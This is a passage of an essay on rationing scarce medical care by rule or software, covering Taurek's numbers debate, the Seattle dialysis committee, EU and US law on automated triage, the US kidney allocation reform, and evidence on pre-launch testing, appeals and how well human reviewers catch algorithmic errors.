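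Taurek argues that no individual stands to lose more than one life, and that David's loss is as great for him as anyone else's is for them. He therefore asks, in a passage from *Save the Five*, "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" He adds that David's friend could permissibly give David the drug, which would be odd if everyone had a duty to save the larger number.

Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that counting people is a way of treating them equally. Each person counts for one, so five count for more than one. David's friend may favour him because people may favour their friends, but a hospital owes the same to all its patients. The reply about friendship is convincing, but the one about counting assumes that lives can be added together, which Taurek denies.

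Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without assuming that lives can be added together. If a rescuer can save either one person or another, their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that the decision is the same as it would have been without them. To give that person's life any weight, the rescuer must let it break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that the newcomer tips the balance only in combination with someone else, so the argument may still implicitly add lives together.

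*Save the Five* offers a better argument for anyone writing a rule. Six people each have a number, and a die has been rolled to choose which one goes to a small island while the other five go to a large one. Nobody knows the result, and the only ship can reach just one island. For any one of the six, say Alex, sending the ship to the large island gives a five-in-six chance of rescue, while sending it to the small one gives a one-in-six chance. If the decision affected only Alex, we should clearly choose the better chance. The same is true of each of the other five, and giving all six the better chance means sending the ship to the large island.

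Taurek himself saw no objection if people who shared a rescue ship agreed in advance to save the greater number, since this would give each of them the best chance of being saved. A hospital that writes its rule before a shortage is in a similar position, so his argument is weaker against that rule than against a doctor deciding at the bedside.

But people have this reason to agree only if they don't know which group they will be in. If a lifelong condition means David always needs the whole supply, the others will outnumber him in every shortage, and the policy gives him no chance. Patients who always need a ventilator for longer than others have the same complaint.

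### What software adds

Any written rule can entrench a contested view, whether or not it is in software. American states sterilised people under statutes for decades. Software makes this worse when each result depends on all the others. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes how Houston's schools dismissed teachers because of scores from a private company's program. The district refused to correct data errors because it would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which would "change all other teachers' reports".

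A waiting list has the same feature, but the American transplant network still restored kidney patients' lost waiting time, so Houston's refusal was not technically necessary.

A printed policy is less likely than software to repeat an error thousands of times unnoticed, and people can at least read its instructions.

It is harder to say how writing the judgement into software affects blame. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon wrongly killed a civilian, it might be unfair to hold either the commander or the programmers responsible. The argument is much weaker for a fixed formula, because someone approved its weights and can answer for them. The problem is also not unique to software, since the Nazi T4 killing programme blurred responsibility with paper forms.

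Another worry is that facts a computer can process will crowd out facts it can't, as with the five-year cap in the UK's liver score. Designers can allow for suffering that a forecast misses, as that scheme does with its separate list for variant syndromes, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand. A doctor can take account of something the form leaves out, though whether this helps patients depends on how doctors use that freedom.

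### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, introduced a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, which allowed patients to have repeated dialysis for years. The dialysis centre that opened in Seattle in 1962 had far more candidates than places. Doctors first ruled out those they considered medically unsuitable, including children and most people over 45. Seven unpaid, anonymous citizens then chose among the rest. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

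The committee considered factors such as income, net worth, marital status, dependants, education, occupation and "future potential", but it had no rule for combining them. The journalist Shana Alexander reported its discussions in *Life* magazine that November. One member took a candidate's church work as a sign of good character. Another argued that saving a father of six was more urgent than saving a father of three, because a widow with six children would find it harder to remarry.

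The members took the task seriously, and they considered children who would lose a parent, a factor that no survival forecast includes. But they tended to prefer people like themselves. In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the lawyer Jesse Dukeminier described the result as "the bourgeoisie sparing the bourgeoisie". A patient the committee turned down could not point to a rule it had broken. The need for such committees largely ended after 1972, when Congress extended Medicare to most people with kidney failure.

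A written rule could have contained the same prejudices, but publicly defending a rule that gives five points for churchgoing is harder than favouring a churchgoer in a private meeting. Publishing the criteria matters more here than writing them down, since the Nazi T4 killing programme also had written criteria and kept them secret.

Defenders of rules also argue that people bend their judgement to suit themselves without noticing, and that adopting a principle beforehand makes this harder. Dancy's answer is to look again at the case as hard as one can, which seems too optimistic. The Seattle members looked hard at each case, and looking harder at a churchgoer's file would probably not have made them question why churchgoing counted. A rule would at least have made them treat two churchgoers alike, and would have given others something to contest and correct.

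### When to let a machine decide

None of this requires a computer, since a clerk could apply a published rule. Vincent Conitzer, who worked on the kidney surveys, gives seven reasons for automating moral decisions in his 2023 paper *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* He doesn't claim that these reasons outweigh the dangers in any particular case.

| Reason to automate | Example | Can people limit the harm? |
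| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | A car meets a sudden accident | No, there is no time for review |
| Scale | A website chooses sensitive adverts for millions of people | Yes, by checking samples |
| Complex optimisation | A kidney exchange chooses among sets of swaps | Yes, by comparing results with a human's choice |
| Better forecasts | A program proposes a treatment | Only if doctors understand its reasons |
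| A transparent process | A program allocates scarce medical resources | Partly, but overruling it makes the process less transparent |
| Poor human judgement | People are tired, drunk, biased or have a personal stake | Sometimes, if another person can check |
| Cost | A health hotline decides which callers reach a person | Yes, by checking samples |

The most convincing reason for a hospital to write the judgement down is that software needs it to find the best set of kidney swaps. If there are 30 possible swaps and each can be included or left out, there are more than a billion combinations. Many of these combinations are impossible, but a committee couldn't compare the rest. It could choose from a shortlist, but the software would need some moral criterion to draw one up.

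Software's speed matters for cars but much less for triage, where staff may have an hour to decide. Transparency is only a potential advantage. Nobody can bribe a program, and auditors can test it on invented patients, but this was little help to the British liver patients whose own doctors barely understood the score.

### Between a formula and free judgement

A rule can forbid certain reasons and leave the rest to judgement. If a rule had barred the Seattle committee from considering income and churchgoing, the committee could still have considered a patient's children. People can often agree on what shouldn't count even when they disagree about the rest. But such a rule doesn't decide who gets the last bed, and a committee member who can't mention churchgoing may praise a patient's "stability" instead. Software has to select someone, so it also needs a rule for choosing between patients.

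A lottery can provide one. In 1970 the ethicist James Childress proposed choosing randomly, or in order of arrival, among all patients who were medically suitable. This avoids judging social worth, but it can cost lives when one side is larger. With David's drug, the options are:

| Method | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
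| Draw one of six names and save that person's side | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 5 |

Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, reads Taurek as requiring that each person get the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can also have. This leads to a coin toss, which loses two lives on average. Drawing names still gives David some chance but loses fewer lives on average. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that a coin toss may be right when two groups are close in size, but not when one is much larger.

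A hospital could also use a lottery when patients' forecasts are nearly equal. If two patients have survival chances of 71% and 69%, choosing by lottery in a hundred such cases would save about 70 people instead of 71, and the difference may be smaller than the error in the forecasts. The hospital would gain a fair procedure, but it would still have to decide how close two forecasts must be to count as equal.

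A hospital could also follow Aristotle and let people make exceptions. The danger is that favouritism returns with them. Conitzer suggests allowing people to overrule a program only by a supermajority. Suppose each member of a panel has a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified exception and a 70% chance of supporting a justified one, and that they judge independently. One person deciding alone would approve 20% of the unjustified requests. If four out of five had to agree, the panel would approve under 1% of them, but it would also approve only 53% of the justified ones, instead of 70%. A supermajority therefore suits a rule that is usually right. (How well people review software in practice is a separate question.)

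Rubel and colleagues draw on Kant and Scanlon to propose a test for the rule itself. Under this test, it is permissible to subject people to a system only if principles that each of them could reasonably endorse would allow it. They say it matters whether the system is reliable, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it puts an unfair share of the burden on some people.

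These criteria come partly from a program that Washington's schools used to dismiss teachers, and one of them, responsibility, fits medicine badly. Teachers can fairly object if they lose their jobs because their pupils are poor. But a hospital that ranked patients by what they were responsible for would have to take points away from people who drank or smoked. The other criteria are easier to apply to medicine. A cancer patient couldn't reasonably endorse a score that treated a tumour as a sign of longer life, especially with so much at stake.

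People can endorse a rule that doesn't benefit them. A patient with a 20% chance of survival could accept, as a fair rule for everyone, that a bed should go to someone with an 80% chance. It is harder to see how a 30-year-old could accept a five-year cap on the counted benefit of a new liver when the cap was chosen because the data were easy to get. But if the hospital removed the cap, a 65-year-old could reasonably object to losing priority to someone who can wait longer. Each could offer the other a serious reason, so the test rules out careless justifications for either rule but doesn't determine which patient should have priority.

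## Legal limits on what a rule may count

When two patients need the last bed, the law mostly forbids certain reasons for choosing between them, and it sometimes requires a person to make the choice. It rarely settles who should get the bed. European countries rely on data-protection law, anti-discrimination law and the EU's AI Act, while the United States relies mainly on civil-rights law.

### Which facts software may use

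The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, bans organisations from using data about a person's health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The ban covers disability, which counts as health data, but not age or sex.

One exception lets health services use such data to treat patients and run the service, provided staff have a duty of secrecy. The ban therefore doesn't stop a triage score from counting a diagnosis. It does more to prevent a score from counting religion, which a hospital seldom needs to know. Even when a patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, staff can record the refusal without recording the belief.

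Organisations must also limit themselves to the facts they need for a stated purpose and may not freely reuse them for another. Such a rule would have forbidden the wartime use of the Dutch population register. An occupier could repeal the rule, but would still be unable to sort people by facts that nobody had recorded.

The ban can extend to proxies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish their partners' names. It held that a name counts as sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a surname or address might count as data about ethnicity. Taken literally, that would cover most databases, and the limits of the principle aren't clear.

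A hospital can't check for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, so the AI Act lets organisations use sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. Amendments in 2026 widened this permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on protected characteristics such as religion, ethnicity or disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification.

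EU directives against race and sex discrimination cover health care. The directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation covers only work, so a disabled patient usually has to rely on national law, such as Britain's Equality Act.

Direct discrimination can be unlawful even when it rests on an accurate statistic. Women live longer than men on average, and EU law once let insurers charge the two sexes different prices if the data supported the difference. The Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011.

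Indirect discrimination is easier to justify. The court explained the test in a 2015 case from Bulgaria, where an electricity company had put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. In such a case, a court asks:

1. Does the rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage?
2. Does it have a legitimate aim?
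3. Does it help to achieve that aim?
4. Could a less harmful rule achieve the aim as well?
5. Is the harm out of proportion to the benefit?

A rule fails if the answer to the second or third question is no, or if the answer to the fourth or fifth is yes. The court added that the company would be discriminating directly if it had chosen the district because of its residents' ethnicity. A hospital that deducted points for a postcode for the same reason would also be discriminating directly.

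The American program that predicted patients' costs is a useful example of how the test works. It put Black patients at a disadvantage. Helping seriously ill people is a legitimate aim, and predicted cost does identify some of them. But the program would probably fail the fourth question, because predicting illness instead of cost served that aim better and did less harm. The hospital might reply that it wanted to save money, but European courts generally don't accept that as sufficient by itself.

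Once a patient presents facts that suggest discrimination, EU law makes the hospital prove that it didn't discriminate. Those facts are hard to get, because one patient can't see how the software scored everyone else.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Losing a ventilator to another patient would surely count as such an effect. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

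The exceptions are narrower for health data. An automated decision that uses such data needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The ordinary exception for medical care isn't enough. A hospital may therefore be free to show doctors a survival score but not to automate decisions based on it.

The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because the agency wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank couldn't explain one it hadn't calculated.

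That case concerned a contract, but later that month Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning to a public agency whose software estimated job seekers' prospects. The reasoning could also apply to a company that sells survival scores to hospitals.

An Amsterdam appeal court had considered the word "solely" in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that employees reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than symbolic. Neither ruling sets a percentage. Doctors who follow a score in 99 cases out of 100 probably draw strongly on it, but the answer is less clear for doctors who follow it in 80.

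The UK's liver score shows how hard it can be to tell whether a decision is solely automated. Surgeons can refuse an offer of a liver, but nobody considers whether the patient ranked second should have been first. For that patient, the ranking is arguably a solely automated decision. A 2025 act relaxed the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR, but kept stricter limits on those that rely on health data.

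People also have a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled for an Austrian who was denied a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and that giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. Telling a patient she wouldn't understand her score, as British staff told Sarah Meredith, would not meet that standard.

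### Emergency triage under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others it calls high-risk. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and the rating leads to unjustified harm. Software that gave dialysis patients extra points for churchgoing might break this ban.

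The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The list covers software that only advises staff, unless the advice makes no material difference to the outcome. That exception doesn't apply if the software profiles individuals, as software that calculates survival scores normally does.

The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. For most uses on the list, the company certifies its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the target variable or the weights.

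The hospital must follow the instructions, keep records, and assign trained staff to oversee the system and give them the authority to overrule it. It must tell patients that it is using the system, and they can ask for an explanation if a decision harms them.

Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes who the system will affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The hospital sends the results to a regulator but doesn't need approval to use the system. A hospital could therefore report that its score tends to rank disabled patients last and still use it, unless another law forbids that.

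These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date may apply to triage software that is also a medical device.

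Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers change them significantly, although the Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Companies therefore have some reason to release triage software before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

The Act also covers only systems that infer how to turn their inputs into results, not programs that only carry out rules people have written. A hospital program that automated the Pittsburgh triage points would probably fall outside it. A formula with weights fitted to patients' records, like the British liver score, is a borderline case.

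### The UN disability convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, covers a rule however it works, whether a person or a computer applies it. Article 25 requires states to "prevent discriminatory denial of health care" because of disability. Article 11 requires them to protect disabled people in emergencies, including natural disasters and armed conflict. The convention's definition of discrimination includes unintended effects and the refusal of reasonable adjustments, such as correcting a SOFA score for someone who has never been able to speak.

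The convention binds states and the EU, not individual hospitals, so it mainly helps patients when their own country's courts or parliament act on it. Some countries let people complain to a UN committee, but its conclusions aren't binding. The convention leaves open whether a hospital may prefer the patient with the better chance of survival when the other patient's chance is lower because of a disability. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but never ratified it.

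### The American rule on decision tools

American hospitals that receive federal money must follow section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its three parts:

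- a hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools;
- it must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected trait;
- it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

HHS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule covers tools that only advise doctors, and even a triage flowchart on paper. It therefore covers the hand-written point systems that the AI Act leaves out. It doesn't apply to billing or scheduling tools that don't affect patient care.

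How much effort is reasonable depends partly on the hospital's resources, whether it has a process for checking tools, and whether it uses them as their developers intended. HHS gives the race-based kidney formula as an example of a risk. A hospital could deal with that risk by switching to the formula without race.

The rule is weaker on proxies. Using a proxy to discriminate is illegal, but hospitals don't have to search for tools that measure race or disability only indirectly. The program that predicted cost had no field for race, but it used age and sex, which would bring it within the second duty. The third duty arguably covers any discrimination the tool causes. Since most medical scores include age, hospitals probably have to examine far more tools than the rule's wording suggests.

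HHS declined to make hospitals tell patients about these tools, partly because of the cost. It expected hospitals to learn about a tool's inputs from disclosures that a federal certification programme required developers to make. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that HHS finalised changes to streamline that programme in October 2026, so hospitals can't assume that the disclosures will continue unchanged.

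The duties to identify tools and reduce risks have applied since 1 May 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025). In October 2025, a federal court voided the parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age and disability.

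The position on race became less certain the following month, when HHS announced that it would no longer enforce a ban on unintended racial effects under Title VI, the main civil-rights law for federally funded programmes. It will still treat statistical gaps as possible evidence of intent to discriminate. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, points out that individuals already couldn't sue over unintended effects under Title VI, so they now have almost no remedy for them under that law.

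The change formally affects only Title VI, but section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether HHS would still act against a program like the one that predicted cost, whose racial gap nobody intended. The kidney formula differs because it used race openly. Disability protections don't depend on Title VI. The separate rule against discounting disabled people's extra years of life would also survive the court settlement that the government proposed in August, as Pavisich (2026) describes it in *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution*.

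### Three rules put to the test

Three hypothetical hospitals have different rules for allocating their last intensive-care bed. The first deducts five points from anyone with cerebral palsy, whatever their chance of survival. The second uses a model trained on patients' records to rank people by their chance of being alive in five years. The third uses a language model to choose between two patients based on their notes.

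| | Points off for cerebral palsy | Five-year survival | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Probably forbidden, because the deduction serves no medical need | Permitted if a doctor really decides | Normally forbidden if staff simply follow the answer |
| EU equality directives | Don't cover disability in health care | Forbid unjustified harm by race or sex | The same, but harder to prove |
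| AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably doesn't apply | Permitted, with checks | Permitted, with checks |
| UN disability convention | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden if it discriminates |

The first rule is the easiest to condemn, but the EU's two most specific sets of rules probably don't cover it. A patient in Europe would have to rely on national law, which should be enough in Britain or Germany.

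The result for the second rule depends heavily on how the hospital describes its aim. Suppose both patients have a 90% chance of surviving their present illness, but one has a muscle disease and only a 40% chance of being alive in five years, compared with 80% for the other. In a hundred such pairs, the rule would give every bed to the patient without the disease, and 80 would be alive after five years, compared with about 60 under a lottery. Under either method, 90 would survive the present illness.

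If the aim is to get people through that illness, a lottery works as well and does less harm, so the rule fails the fourth question in the European test. If the aim is five-year survival, the rule passes that question, and a court must then decide whether 20 more survivors justify giving no beds to people with the disease. Germany's constitutional court has objected to using long-term survival as a criterion in intensive care, but courts in other countries could disagree.

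American law is also unsettled on this rule. AAKP (2022), an association of kidney patients, signed a letter that cites a provision of the Affordable Care Act against valuing extra life less for people who are elderly, disabled or terminally ill. But that provision restricts how the federal health secretary uses research, not how a hospital chooses between patients.

The model's use of age raises another problem. HHS's age discrimination regulations let a programme use age as a proxy for another characteristic if it needs to know that characteristic, age is a reasonable guide to it, and measuring it directly for each person is impractical. A hospital that could easily measure frailty would have trouble defending age as a substitute.

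The main difficulty with the language model is proof. Its answer may change with the wording of the notes, so a patient might not be able to show what would have happened under a different label. In a 1989 case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss, the Court of Justice held that if nobody can tell how a pay system works and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate. A hospital facing the same demand would need test results, because it would have no written criterion to defend. But one patient's case wouldn't provide an average like the one the Danish workers used as evidence.

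The AI Act may also make the hospital responsible as the system's provider if the hospital uses a general chatbot for triage, a purpose the developer never intended. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, draft EU guidance would make the developer responsible too unless its documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. In the United States, using a tool outside its intended purpose counts against a hospital when HHS judges whether the hospital made reasonable efforts. It is less clear whether the word "Black" in a doctor's notes is an "input variable" that triggers the duty to check the tool.

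### Weapons, advice and unprotected groups

These laws largely don't cover military software. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR generally doesn't apply to national security. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which medics treat the wounded, so software that put a country's own soldiers ahead of more urgently wounded prisoners would break it. But the law of war sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths in attacks, and UN talks haven't produced binding rules on autonomous weapons.

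The GDPR is the main law that leaves a gap for software that only gives advice. If a doctor seriously considers a biased recommendation and follows it, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the patient has no right to contest it under Article 22. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that many of the risks of discrimination are similar whether a computer decides or only advises, because people tend to trust its advice. Professional guidelines are also hard to challenge. A private medical association wrote Germany's triage recommendations, so the disabled people who objected to them had to complain about parliament's failure to act.

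Zuiderveen Borgesius also warns that software can sort people into new groups that no anti-discrimination law protects. Suppose a hospital's model gives lower priority to patients who have missed appointments, because such patients tend to do worse after treatment. This usually wouldn't break anti-discrimination law unless someone could show that missed appointments were a proxy for ethnicity, disability or another protected characteristic.

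## Public design, testing, appeal and human review

The law leaves most of a rule's content to the institution that uses it, and the EU's AI Act requires assessments but doesn't require anyone to approve them. Patients therefore depend heavily on how the institution designs, tests, changes and supervises its software. There is some evidence on which of these safeguards work.

### Ten years to rewrite a kidney rule

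In the United States, software ranks the roughly 100,000 people waiting for a kidney each time one becomes available from a dead donor. Between 2003 and 2014, the national transplant network rewrote the rules for this ranking, largely in public. David Robinson describes the process in his book *Voices in the Code* and, more briefly, in a talk at Data & Society, a research institute.

The old rules often gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient, who might die while it still worked well, and an old donor's kidney to a young patient, who would probably need another transplant. The first plan to fix this was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. According to the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, the plan was particularly popular among doctors, who liked to think that one year of life was as good as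 any other.

In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors discussed the plan at an airport hotel in Dallas. Among them was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. Grawe objected that the plan would punish him for looking after himself, because the longer he kept his own kidneys working, the older he would be when he needed a new one, and the lower he would rank.

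A separate non-profit organisation simulated the plan and broke down the results by age. It found that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. The committees dropped the plan.

The next proposal would have given the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and matched the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The government argued that this would violate the Age Discrimination Act, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The final rule, which took effect in December 2014, kept the plan for the best fifth but allocated most of the other kidneys mainly by waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of the day a patient joined the list. This helped people with poor access to health care, who tend to join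 late, and the racial gap in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

Public comment clearly changed the American result. British patients had less success when they warned that the liver score's five-year cap would hurt the young. The American network had published a clear forecast, its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of its board seats for patients, donors and their families, and a federal law supported the objection about age.

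Before the launch, the network's simulations projected that the final rule would add about 8,000 years of life annually. If that projection was right, adopting the rule five years earlier would have added about 40,000 years of life. The network might have avoided part of the loss from the delay by introducing less disputed changes first, such as the new way of counting waiting time, while it continued to debate age.

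Ten years of debate also missed a large problem. Kidneys went first to patients in the zone where the donor had died, and median waiting times were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. Robinson read thousands of pages about the new rules and found hardly any discussion of these zones. The network began replacing the zones only after Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued in November 2017. It replaced those for lungs within days and those for kidneys in 2021. Consultation also tends to miss people who never reach the waiting list, since they have little reason to attend a meeting about how to rank the patients on it.

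### Tests before the first patient

The kidney simulation was useful because its results were broken down by age. A total for all patients would have shown a gain in years of life, but not which age groups lost years.

Testers can also take an invented patient, change one fact and run the software again. If adding a tumour to the file lengthens predicted survival without a transplant, as it could in the British liver score, somebody should have to explain why before launch. The same check would have exposed the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. It takes little effort, and testers don't need to understand how the model works.

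Testers can change one fact about a patient and see whether the software's result changes, but this check only finds faults in how the software treats the facts it uses. The American program that predicted patients' costs had no field for race, so to find racial bias, testers would have had to compare how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. Changing one fact can also create a patient who couldn't exist, such as a man who has never smoked but has a smoker's lungs.

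A fixed formula always gives the same answer, so one comparison per patient is enough, but a language model may need many. If it gives a wrong answer in 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. For an error rate of 1%, they need 299 runs, and those test only one wording of one case.

Tests achieve little unless a bad result can delay the launch. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to assess the requests. About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, according to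 records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. CMS kept the launch date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready.

Approving everything was a sensible fallback because it risked money rather than access to treatment. A transplant programme can't approve everyone, so it has to choose a substitute rule in advance, such as the previous score.

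The institution should publish the target variable, weights, thresholds and test results before launch, but that may not be enough. Stanford HAI reports that Robinson found the kidney rules hard to understand even with extensive documentation, and that a few minutes with insiders changed his view of the rules. A public calculator, like the one that showed Sarah Meredith how much age affected her liver score, would help more people than another long document.

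Critics of publication worry, with some reason, that doctors will game a rule they can read. After the United States changed its heart transplant rules in 2018 to favour patients on certain temporary heart pumps, doctors began to use those pumps much more often. But transplant doctors need to know the main criteria to do their jobs, so keeping the criteria secret would mostly hide them from patients. It is better to base a score on facts that are hard to manipulate.

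### Changes, monitoring and an end date

An institution has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the software. Testing only changes to the weights isn't enough, as the accidental change to the British liver scheme in 2019 showed. A safer policy is to keep a fixed set of invented patients, run the old and new versions on it, and have someone explain every difference before the new version goes live.

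A new use needs new tests even if the code stays the same. CMS chose mostly non-urgent treatments for the first year of its pilot, partly because delaying them seemed less dangerous. But a 2025 planning document in EFF's records lists air ambulances and cancer treatment as possible additions. A system that handles back injections well could still be dangerous if used for these services.

Monitoring by group can find harm that the tests missed, but it is slow when the group is small. Suppose 50 people from a small group join a waiting list each year, and each has an 8% chance of dying while waiting, so about four die in a typical year. If eight die after a change to the software, the change may be the cause, but chance alone would produce eight or more deaths in about one year in 23. More people could die while the institution waits for another year's figures. It should therefore decide beforehand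 how large a gap will trigger an investigation, and who can suspend the software in the meantime.

An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from a system's critics to its supporters, who must show that it works. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets an end date of 31 December 2031 for the Medicare pilot and divides it into two three-year agreements. A harmful system could still run for six years, so an expiry date can't replace the power to stop it early. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the Senate voted 46–50 in July 2026 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a funding ban in June, but the bill stalled. Congress could revive the ban in the next spending bill, since the current funding law runs out on 11 December.

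### What an appeal has to offer

To challenge a score, a patient must be able to see the facts the software used, the score itself, and roughly what score would have led to treatment. There must also be people with the power to correct a wrong fact and to decide that the rule doesn't fit the case.

The UK's National Appeals Panel decides whether patients who don't meet the standard criteria can join the liver transplant list. The patient's doctors send the case to the country's other liver transplant centres, each of which has one vote, and an adult's appeal normally needs four votes in favour to succeed. Centres have 12 hours to respond if the patient could die within days. Otherwise the panel aims to decide within five working days.

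| Appeals, 2011–2020 | Number | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, most urgent cases | 56 | 52 (93%) |
| Adults, other cases | 83 | 66 (80%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those survived for at least five years. Another ten became too ill for a transplant while they waited. The panel evidently chose patients who could do well. It's harder to know whether it was right to refuse 19 other adults, because none of them received a transplant through their appeals.

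The panel received only about 15 appeals a year, and doctors decided which cases to send. Nobody knows how many patients had a good case but no doctor willing to make it. The panel decides only who joins the list, and the liver scheme still has no appeal against a patient's place in the ranking. Even so, the panel's decisions can improve the standard criteria. If it keeps approving patients with the same condition, the criteria should probably include that condition.

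In the Medicare pilot, doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim. A patient who can't risk having to pay therefore has no practical way to appeal.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Many policies rely on a person to check what the software recommends. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 of these policies in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. He adds that promising human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty program and then blame the employee who was supposed to catch its errors.

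Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen support the first claim. In 2019 they asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would commit crimes or miss court if released before trial. People who saw a program's risk score still predicted less accurately than the program alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the program was. They also responded to the scores with bias, raising their risk predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones.

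Professionals can be misled too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The table shows how often they classified a scan correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
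| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Explaining a model's advice may not help human reviewers much. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by 11 percentage points, or by 9 when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

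People can also ignore advice. Megan Stevenson found that bail decisions changed only a little after Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score in 2011, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

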